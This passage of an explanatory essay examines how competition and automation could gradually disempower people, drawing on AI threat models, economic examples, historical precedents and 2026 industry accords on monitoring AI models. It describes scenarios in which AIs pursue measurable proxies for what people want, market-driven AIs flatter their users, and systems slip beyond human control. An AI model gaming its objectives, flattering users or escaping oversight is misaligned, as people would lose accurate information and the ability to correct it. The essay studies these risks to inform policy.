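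Carlsmith's example of the hired guard showed that people can stop supplying labor and still direct it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that whole societies can do this, because supplying labor has given people much of their power to direct institutions.

### Earlier versions

Christiano described a similar decline in 2019, in the first half of his essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure. A police force can count reported crimes, for example, but it can lower that number by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. Machine learning could make institutions far better at lowering the number without making them much better at preventing crime. Christiano feared that such figures would keep improving while people slowly lost the ability to understand or change what was happening. The AIs in his scenario pursue a measurable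 substitute for what people want, so it assumes a greater failure of alignment than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires.

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a *production web*, a group of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Suppose a mine sells metal to a robot factory, the factory sells robots to a power company, and the power company sells electricity to the mine. Each replaces its managers with AI because automated rivals decide faster, and each prefers automated partners because they close deals faster. Eventually the companies can grow without human workers or customers, and they may use up farmland or clean water that people need and machines don't. Nobody plans this, and no single company can prevent it, because another will take the place of any that refuses to automate. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell,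 in which such companies have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being".

### The economy

Today, people do most of the work and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of output at about 60 percent. Someone who wants coffee can get it because farmers, shippers and baristas work to supply it, and can pay for it with money earned from their own work. If AI does most of the work, most people lose the income that gives businesses a reason to supply what they want.

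*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AIs, and later with AIs alone. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. Automation can also happen faster because people expect it. If students think AI will soon do all accounting, for example, fewer will study accounting, and firms will have more reason to automate.

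The loss could be relative or absolute. In the milder case, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, as the spenders did when the savers overtook them. In the worse case, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, though entertainment might be almost free.

Labor's share of income can't yet show whether institutions have begun to depend less on people. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described the US share as remarkably stable for more than a century. Even a clear fall would have several possible explanations.

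Workers' pay can rise even as labor's share of output falls. If output grows from 100 to 150 while pay grows from 60 to 75, labor's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, but workers earn a quarter more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labor's share in twelve industrialized economies is above the level at which wages would be highest, so a technology that lowered it would raise pay. This result assumes competitive markets. Companies with market power can also reduce labor's share, with or without AI, and in that case workers may be worse off. The paper also warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital.

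### A state that doesn't need wages

Suppose a government cares only about its revenue and takes 30 percent of all wages and profits. It spends 8 units a year on schools and hospitals, and wages would fall by half without them. AI then triples the country's income but cuts wages to a quarter of their old level.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 60 | 15 |
| **Profits** | 40 | 285 |
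| **Tax revenue** | 30 | 90 |
| **Cost of schools and hospitals** | 8 | 8 |
| **Tax lost by closing them** | 9 | 2.25 |

Before AI, the government would save 8 units by closing the schools and hospitals but lose 9, so even this selfish government keeps them open. After AI, it would still save 8 but lose only 2.25. Schools and hospitals now take about 9 percent of its revenue instead of 27 percent, so the government can afford them more easily, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

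Oil-rich countries offer a partial precedent. A *rentier state* lives on income such as oil revenue, so it depends less on taxing its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money has also paid for extensive public services. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the latter two. People can live well under such a government and still have little power to make it keep providing for them.

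Many states might fail to collect the AI profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that gets its AI services from a foreign company. The company charges local businesses a tax-deductible license fee and books the profit abroad, so ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing from AI. A tax on robots misses the larger profits from software, while a levy on AI revenue works much better. A country without such a levy could lose its wage taxes and gain little in return. Its government would still depend on its people, but both would have little money.

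In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi doubts that taxes are crucial to people's influence over government. On this view, ordinary people have influence mainly because of what they could do if the government ignored them, such as rebelling or refusing to work. AI would also weaken these threats. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Better intent alignment makes this part of the problem worse, because machines that faithfully obey the government would do neither, and they could also help it find and stop protests before they grew.

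### Culture

Songs, customs and beliefs have survived only when people passed them on. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that held them, while beliefs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. This never reliably protected people from harmful ideas, and it would protect them even less if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another.

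Kulveit and colleagues find a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

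People would still choose what to read and watch. One participant in an online discussion of the argument imagined that groups friendly to human interests fund 1 percent of the AIs that produce content and their opponents fund 99 percent. If a small budget is enough to make content about as absorbing as people can bear, both sides' content will be equally entertaining, and people can pick the message they prefer. Kulveit replies to critics that culture largely determines what people prefer, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand.

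*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole decline begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms that have made politics more radical, but researchers disagree about how much of that change the algorithms caused.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence companies, governments and the public have on one another can do harm as easily as good. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, so strength in one area might make up for weakness in another. But the tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

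Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, they may ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That solves the immediate problem, but the state then controls their livelihood just when it no longer needs their taxes. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they hear, including about the state itself.

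The same connections could also keep things stable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, argues that people who stay rich will probably keep their cultural influence, because they will pay for culture that helps them live well. The downward spiral can therefore start only with a loss that the other areas fail to repair, and the critics doubt that people with obedient AIs would let that happen.

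### Could people see it coming?

Christiano replied to Critch's production web that if AIs do what their operators want, the operators can ask where events are heading and tell the AIs to prevent anything they dislike. AIs that served each company's shareholders would notice that the companies were harming those shareholders and would coordinate to stop the harm. Greenblatt repeated the objection in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that people could entrust their wealth to AI representatives that invest and bargain as well as any rival, and would then roughly keep their share, as in the strategy-stealing argument. They wouldn't need to cooperate, since shareholders and board members have selfish reasons not to vote away their power.

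*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this to the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. They could consult truthful AIs, and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

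David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, accepts that this might be enough but isn't sure that faithful representatives could solve collective problems. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make commitments while the weaker states refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power later. Duvenaud thinks the central question is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Nobody knows, though the methods for safer bargaining described earlier give some reason to think they could get easier.

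Another defender of the argument imagined two competing teams of people and AIs. The people in the first tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Those in the second add that they must stay in charge. The first team wins because its AI has fewer restrictions, but its people may no longer be in control. The second team's requirement is an example of an inherent disadvantage. However, people can let an AI make every decision and still own what it earns, just as an investment fund's clients own the returns on decisions its managers make. The second team loses much only if keeping ownership makes it much less competitive, and intent alignment should keep that effect small.

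Kulveit himself replies that he expects a government's AIs to obey the government as an institution, with its leaders gradually coming to approve whatever the system proposes. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it works or how the revenue is used. A participant objected that British kings didn't lose their power so quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove out another. Leaders who see their power slipping would probably fight to keep it too. If they won by making the AIs obey them personally, the result would be closer to dictatorship than to human powerlessness.

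People may also ignore good advice from AIs. One participant pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked any economist whether price controls would harm Venezuela, so an AI adviser might not have changed his mind. Another imagined that only 1 percent of people listen to their AIs. Human control over the future might then shrink a hundredfold, but this would be a one-time loss, like the one Christiano described. The reply was that this argument holds for investments but not for treaties. If half of the decision makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

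Competition could even limit the supply of good advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a market in which customers prefer flattering AIs and developers stop selling truthful ones because their answers make the developers look bad. The essay calls this more convincing than its author expected but still doubtful, because AIs have to be accurate wherever customers can check their answers, and a company's own staff would want the truth.

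Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that scenarios of gradual decline leave out organized resistance. They include feedback that makes each loss worse but not feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, new political movements and hostile public opinion. People might react strongly just because they expect advanced AI to arrive. This omission is a serious gap in the original argument. However, resistance works best while employers and governments still need people, so it would have much less force if it came after automation.

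### Does owning capital protect people?

If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that humanity as a whole would keep its economic power. Even if AIs earned wages, copying would keep those wages low, as with the digital workers described earlier, and governments could tax whatever AIs still earned.

That conclusion doesn't mean every person is protected. Suppose one family earns $60,000 a year and has $20,000 invested, while another has $2 million invested. If wages disappear and investments pay 5 percent, the first family gets $1,000 a year and the second gets $100,000. If AI then makes every investment ten times as valuable, the first family gets $10,000 a year, still far less than it used to earn.

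Owners also have to keep what they own. Kulveit points out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. The critical essay's author asked why that dependence would matter more than it does today. Another participant answered that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Owners can struggle to acquire new kinds of wealth too. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But such barriers mainly favor well-connected people over others and give AIs no advantage over people.

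Duvenaud compares future people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. The monkeys have loyal human representatives, and some own index funds. Businesses and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it until the monkeys have to sell, and then rent uses up their money. Whether this happens to people depends on how fast their costs rise compared with their income. If rent starts at a fifth of a family's investment income and grows three percentage points a year faster than that income, it will consume all of it in about 54 years. People who own their land, or own shares in whatever makes land expensive, are much safer.

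All of this assumes that AIs can't own property. One of the paper's authors expects that rule to be among the first safeguards to fail. It is hard to see why competition would force people to let AIs own property, since an owner can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep the profit. People might instead grant AIs property out of sympathy, but then the loss would come from a change in values rather than from competition.

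### Competition between states and within them

A government with no foreign rivals could still abandon people it no longer needed. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how this might happen. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. If AI and robots replaced workers, innovators and soldiers, a rich elite would have reason to dismantle public education and no reason to support a basic income. The elite would keep its power, and inequality would become extreme. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. Companies still compete to automate in this scenario, but the elite would cut spending on everyone else even if the savings gave it no advantage over a rival.

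The elite would lose control as well only if some rivalry prevented its members from spending resources on what they value. Competition between states could do this, but the strength of the pressure depends on how much that spending costs. In the earlier example, schools and hospitals cost 8 units out of a national income of 300. Suppose that an equally rich rival invests that 2.7 percent of its income instead, at a return of 10 percent a year. The rival's economy would grow about 0.27 percentage points faster and take more than 800 years to become nine times as large as the first state's. If AI raised the return to 100 percent a year, this would take about 82 years.

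A government that cares about its people could accept gradual losses for a long time and use some of its wealth to negotiate. War leaves less time, because a state can lose everything to a neighbor that is only slightly stronger. A world government would remove that danger, but it wouldn't give the people in charge any new reason to look after those whose work they don't need.

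## What history shows about competition and values

No state has yet used transformative AI to compete, but for thousands of years people have given up things they valued to keep pace with rivals, and they have occasionally refused to. Before he worked on AI, Dafoe studied why technology often seems to follow a course that nobody chose, which is a broad version of this problem.

Many historians of technology argue that people do choose how technology develops. When they study the history of the bicycle or the airplane, they find people with competing ideas and many dead ends. On this view, technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

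In 2015 Dafoe named this idea *military–economic adaptationism*. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it at first. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. A community can paint or build as it likes while this takes few resources. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it has to survive economic competition and, eventually, a hostile neighbor. Dafoe ranks environmental pressures above both economic and military ones, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust its own land.

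The claim fits long periods and large areas better than single decisions. Wars are rare in any one town or decade but common over centuries. Dafoe compares historians who dismiss such patterns to scientists who reject the idea that the moon moves the sea because they study how wind makes ripples. Governments also respond to wars that haven't happened yet, which makes the theory hard to test, because a reform driven by fear of invasion can look just like one driven by national pride.

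The pressure also varies in strength. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, so fear of invasion has little effect on its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. He gave the example of Britain's local power stations, which suited its decentralized democracy but were replaced by a national grid when they became too expensive. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament set up the body that built the grid in 1926, so the wish for cheaper electricity probably mattered more than war.

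### Japan after 1853

Dafoe's example of a society that deliberately gave up a useful military technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In his account, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years later, the shogunate had fallen.

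The part about guns is mostly a myth, which Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* popularized. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians reject it. In the domain of Matsumoto in 1687, for example, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. Peasants used them mainly to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became tools for some owners and symbols of rank for others.

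The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, and they paid some gunsmiths even when those gunsmiths produced nothing. Flintlocks reached Japan by 1643 but never replaced the older matchlocks, because a country at peace had little reason to improve its weapons. So Japan kept its guns but stopped developing them. This correction barely weakens Dafoe's argument, since the gap between Japanese and Western weapons left the shogunate unable to refuse Perry.

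According to Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, the shogun ruled only 15 percent of Japan directly and could not tax the roughly 260 other domains. Four of these domains overthrew him in 1868 and returned power to the emperor. They had fought under anti-Western slogans, which they dropped once in charge. The new government abolished the domains, disarmed the samurai and replaced their rice stipends with bonds. Between 1871 and 1873 it introduced a new currency, a land tax, public schools and conscription.

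Many people resisted. Peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874, in some places because of a rumor that officials were draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners through the telegraph wires. Samurai who had lost their stipends and their right to carry swords also revolted, for the last time in 1877. The government crushed all the revolts, and by 1895 it had defeated China in a war.

Japan kept its independence, which Korea and Vietnam lost to foreign powers, but to do so it gave up the self-government of its domains and the samurai's whole way of life. Whether this was value erosion depends on whose values count. A farmer's son could now go to school and was no longer bound to a hereditary class, but he also had to serve in the army. Mass education happened to be a competitive advantage, but it might not have been.

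China faced much the same threat and responded very differently. Until the 1900s its reforms were mostly limited to Western weapons and industry, and in 1877 its first working railway was torn up amid local unrest. Koyama and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a government's power weakens with distance from its base. Japan was small enough for a government to defend from one base, so uniting the country made it safer and easier to reform. China faced European navies on its coast and Russia on its land frontier. Its court needed strong provinces to respond to both but feared losing control of them. In 1911 and 1912 the provinces declared independence and the dynasty collapsed.

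Dafoe's theory fits both outcomes, since it holds that societies either adapt or lose out. It therefore predicts that certain ways of life won't last, but little about what will replace them. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising technological paths in premodern societies, argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume, though it also raises the question of whether these cases tell us much about the modern era. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* credits him with showing that achievements of the Tokugawa period, which included two centuries of isolation, laid many of the foundations for later reform.

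Wiblin pointed out that Japan could go its own way for so long because the sea made it hard to invade. Nuclear weapons might similarly protect a state that declined to race for AI, unless a rival's AI could find or disable them. But that state might have much less time than Japan, which fell two centuries behind and still had about fifteen years to reorganize after Perry's visit. A few years of rapid progress in AI could open a gap just as wide.

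### The spread of farming

Farming is an older and grimmer example, because the people who took it up often became less healthy. Work in the 1980s linked it to shorter adults and more signs of bone disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have largely confirmed the decline in height, though people occasionally stayed as tall or grew slightly taller. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 centimeters shorter. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

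Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine, and lived in settlements where infections spread easily. But height is only a rough guide to how well they lived. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that people were smaller while the population was growing. The researchers suggest that their bodies may have used energy to fight disease and have children at the expense of growth.

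Farming didn't clearly save work either. Early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did, according to *Spread of the cycles*. Crops also need more processing, so farmers may have had to work harder for the same amount of food, as *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* points out.

*Spread of the cycles* explains how farming could spread even if it left people worse off. Suppose the wild food in a valley provides 100 full diets a year, however many people gather it, so each forager's share shrinks as the population grows. Farming provides 0.8 of a full diet per person as long as there is spare land. Foraging is better until there are 125 people, when each forager's share also falls to 0.8. Beyond that, it makes sense for some to farm. If the population then grows to 1,000, everyone is worse off than the first 100 foragers were, but they can't all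 return to foraging, because wild food would feed only a tenth of them. Societies could go back while their numbers were still low, and some did.

In this explanation, population growth leads people to adopt farming even without pressure from rivals. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* similarly starts from the premise that farmers are no better than foragers at harvesting energy from a territory, and that population growth pushes both to live in larger groups and use the land more intensely. Competition matters once, say, 1,000 farmers want the next valley, where 100 foragers live. Ancient DNA shows that farmers of Anatolian ancestry replaced most of the foraging population in much of Europe. Foragers who refused to farm may have stayed healthier, but most lost their land.

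Of all these cases, farming comes closest to value erosion in the full sense, since the losses lasted for thousands of years and nobody had planned them. But they weren't permanent, and many descendants of those farmers are now taller and far richer than any forager was. The losses lasted as long as population growth used up whatever extra food people produced. AI could bring that condition back in a stronger form if digital workers can copy themselves at will. But a modern government could at least measure any losses, whereas no early farmer could have known that people had been taller a thousand years before.

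### Taxes, labor rights and pollution rules

Modern governments also compete for companies, which can move their factories and profits to countries that tax or regulate them less. The evidence for a race to the bottom is clearest in corporate tax. The average rate in rich countries fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to less than 35 percent in 2001. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 of these countries and estimated that when the others cut their rates by 1 percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this effect only among countries that let capital move freely.

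With a response of this size, tax rates fall but don't reach zero. If every country cuts its rate by 1 point for its own reasons, each then cuts another 0.7 points because the others did, then 0.49, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. Many governments also maintained their revenue by removing deductions. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent, though American multinationals later won exemptions from much of the agreement.

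Countries that keep their tax rates high can lose a lot of taxable profit. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies shift 36 percent of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. Companies do much of this on paper, without moving their factories.

Results on workers' rights are mixed. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) examined 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that governments tended to weaken protections when other countries did. They did this more by failing to enforce laws than by changing them. In *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?*, Mosley and Uno (2007) found that developing countries with more trade had weaker rights to organize and bargain, while those that received more foreign investment had stronger ones.

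Environmental rules fit the simple story that competition lowers standards least well. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how US states enforced federal pollution laws and found that they followed competitors that became stricter as well as those that became more lenient. The political scientist David Vogel named the spread of stricter rules the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Car makers wanted to sell in California, and building one clean model for everyone was often cheaper than building two.

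A rule about what people may sell in a large market is therefore safer than a tax on profits, because a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Such a rule works only while companies need the market's customers. AI would weaken it if Kulveit and colleagues are right that automated companies could increasingly trade with each other. Profits from software are also easier to move than profits from a factory.

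### The atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. An American committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The committee didn't think inspection would be enough, because peaceful reactors and bombs need many of the same materials. If the authority alone could run the dangerous plants, a country that seized one would give everyone else a clear warning.

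Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments, which no great power could veto, for violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and work out the controls later, with the great powers keeping their vetoes.

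Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs at once, the Soviet Union could have kept building its own in secret. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and a majority on its side at the UN. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

A better plan might have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any real control. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

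By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons since 1940 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. The two countries never used the weapons on each other, and they agreed to limit their missiles after satellites made it possible to count them. Verification could matter as much for AI. Software is easier to hide than a missile, though the largest data centers are not.

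### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that a leading power can accept a large competitive cost for a moral aim. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when it was still profitable. For the next sixty years the Royal Navy hunted slave ships, and British diplomats paid or pressured other countries to stop trading. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The cost estimate includes losses beyond naval spending, such as the business British sugar planters lost to rivals who could still import slaves.

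That is expensive, but a strong economy could survive it. If a rival had invested the same 1.8 percent each year at a 10 percent return, its economy would have grown about 0.18 percentage points faster. After sixty years it would have gained about 11 percent on Britain, too little to overturn Britain's lead.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery once it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted. Kaufmann and Pape support the view that Britain made a real sacrifice by turning against slavery, and they attribute it mainly to domestic politics. Religious Dissenters cared intensely about the issue, and governments with narrow majorities needed their votes.

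The campaign worked partly because Britain could make its rivals share the cost. In 1850, for example, its warships entered Brazilian ports to attack slave ships, and Brazil soon ended the trade. A country with a similar lead in AI could be careful without falling behind, and might be able to make others careful too. Both become harder as its rivals catch up. Such strength is also dangerous. British forces attacked Lagos in 1851 in the name of ending the slave trade, and Britain annexed it ten years later.

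### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 achieved its aim without a dominant navy to enforce it. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each country gained from using cheap CFCs and bore only a small part of the damage, so each had a reason to keep using them while others gave them up.

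The treaty changed this by restricting trade in CFCs, and in some products that contain them, between members and outsiders. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this gave countries a reason to join once enough others had. Suppose a country saves 10 units a year by staying out but loses a quarter of a unit in trade for every 1 percent of the world market that belongs to the treaty. It is better off joining once members make up more than 40 percent of the market. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change.

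Producers' incentives also changed. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed limits, but it came to support an international agreement under which its rivals would face the same limits and it could sell substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. When factories in eastern China secretly began using one of these chemicals again after 2012, monitoring stations detected the emissions, which fell once the evidence became public.

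People could protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators or losing much competitively, because chemists could replace CFCs with something that worked nearly as well. AI developers don't yet have a similar substitute. A model that is much safer but much less useful would be hard to sell to customers or armies, and even a treaty would leave its members with a strong reason to cheat. Technical research could change this if it made models safer without making them much less useful.

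### Ostrom's villages and fisheries

Small communities have solved similar problems without a treaty or a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbors could easily see how many cows a family had kept. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots at the start of the season and moved to the next spot every day, so each got a turn at the best ones. If someone took the wrong spot, the fisher whose turn it was would find them there.

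In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who was allowed to use the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. The people who watched for cheating were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeated offenses, quarrels were easy to settle, and governments let the users organize themselves. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found good support for these principles.

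Each user gave up some fish or grazing and kept a resource that would otherwise have collapsed. The sacrifice was safe because outsiders couldn't come and take what the members had left. Ostrom also described failures. At Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, for example, more new boats arrived than the local fishers could control.

The leading AI developers are few enough to know each other, and they have to deal with each other repeatedly, which should help them cooperate. But they can't see into each other's laboratories as villagers can see each other's cows, and they can't easily keep newcomers out. In a 1999 article on global resources, Ostrom and several colleagues warned that local lessons might not carry over when change is fast and agreement has to cover the whole world. A village that chooses bad rules can learn from neighbors with better ones, which isn't possible when the whole world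 follows the same rules.

### Why survivors see a good record

Old institutions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that happened to last and many that failed left few records. A much stronger selection effect underlies Bostrom's warning against trusting past progress, since only planets where life survived have anyone to look back on their history.

Suppose two theories seem equally likely. Under the first, life survives long enough to produce observers on 90 percent of the planets where it begins, and under the second it does so on 0.1 percent. A visitor who picked one of these planets at random and found observers there should consider the first theory 900 times as likely as the second. The planet's inhabitants can't draw this conclusion from their past, because it would look the same to them under either theory. Some philosophers disagree and argue that simply existing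 is evidence for the theory with more observers.

This filter hides only disasters that leave no survivors. If Britain had kept its slave trade or the ozone treaty had failed, people would still be around, so both successes count as ordinary evidence. Eight decades without a nuclear war are less reassuring, to the extent that such a war would have killed everyone. Survivors may also fail to notice gradual losses, because they may hold the values that won and see the result as progress.

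Bostrom also argues that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the trend could change direction once different conditions reward different kinds of minds.

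## Which interventions the argument supports, and their dangers

People can change what those conditions reward, but a remedy for one kind of competition may not work on another. A treaty won't restrain a power-maximizer that has no reason to sign it, and banning power-maximizers wouldn't have helped the two countries in the first example. The mildest remedies change the incentives of parties who would rather not race, while the most drastic require a power that can overrule everyone.

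### Making defeat less costly

In the basic contest, two parties compete for a prize worth 100 units. Each spends 25 and ends up with 25. If they agree beforehand to divide 60 units of the prize equally, whoever wins, only 40 are left to compete for, so each spends 10 and ends up with 40. Sharing also reduces what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, since a team that benefits from its rival's success minds losing less. In their model, reducing enmity can be enough to restore full safety.

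In 2020 a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including Dafoe, proposed a *windfall clause* for AI companies. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an enormous level, such as 1 percent of the world's output. The promise has a low expected cost while nobody knows who will win, but a company that rich might find ways to avoid paying. Rivals could instead exchange shares now, so that each owns part of the other, though competition authorities might object. Both arrangements work only if courts can enforce them against the winner. Giving every participant a share could also attract more participants, which makes the outcome worse in most race models.

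Sharing AI profits with the public addresses a different problem, that institutions may stop needing people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A dividend from AI profits would be safer if a constitution guaranteed the payment, and people can demand such a guarantee more effectively while the economy still needs their work.

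### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to do the same, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

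The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

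The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no common auditor or tests, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord also does not limit how capable AI becomes or how quickly, so all six companies could comply fully and keep racing. It could still help indirectly, since restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can observe each other. To provide that visibility, an auditor would have to inform a public body or the other companies, not only the board of the company that pays for the audit. The signatories left open turning the measures into law. A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around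 the start of February 2027, going by the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that one milestone he had in mind was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

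On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This resembles the worry about value erosion, but OpenAI describes a danger from AI that people can't understand, while competition could still force the owners of well-understood AIs to race.

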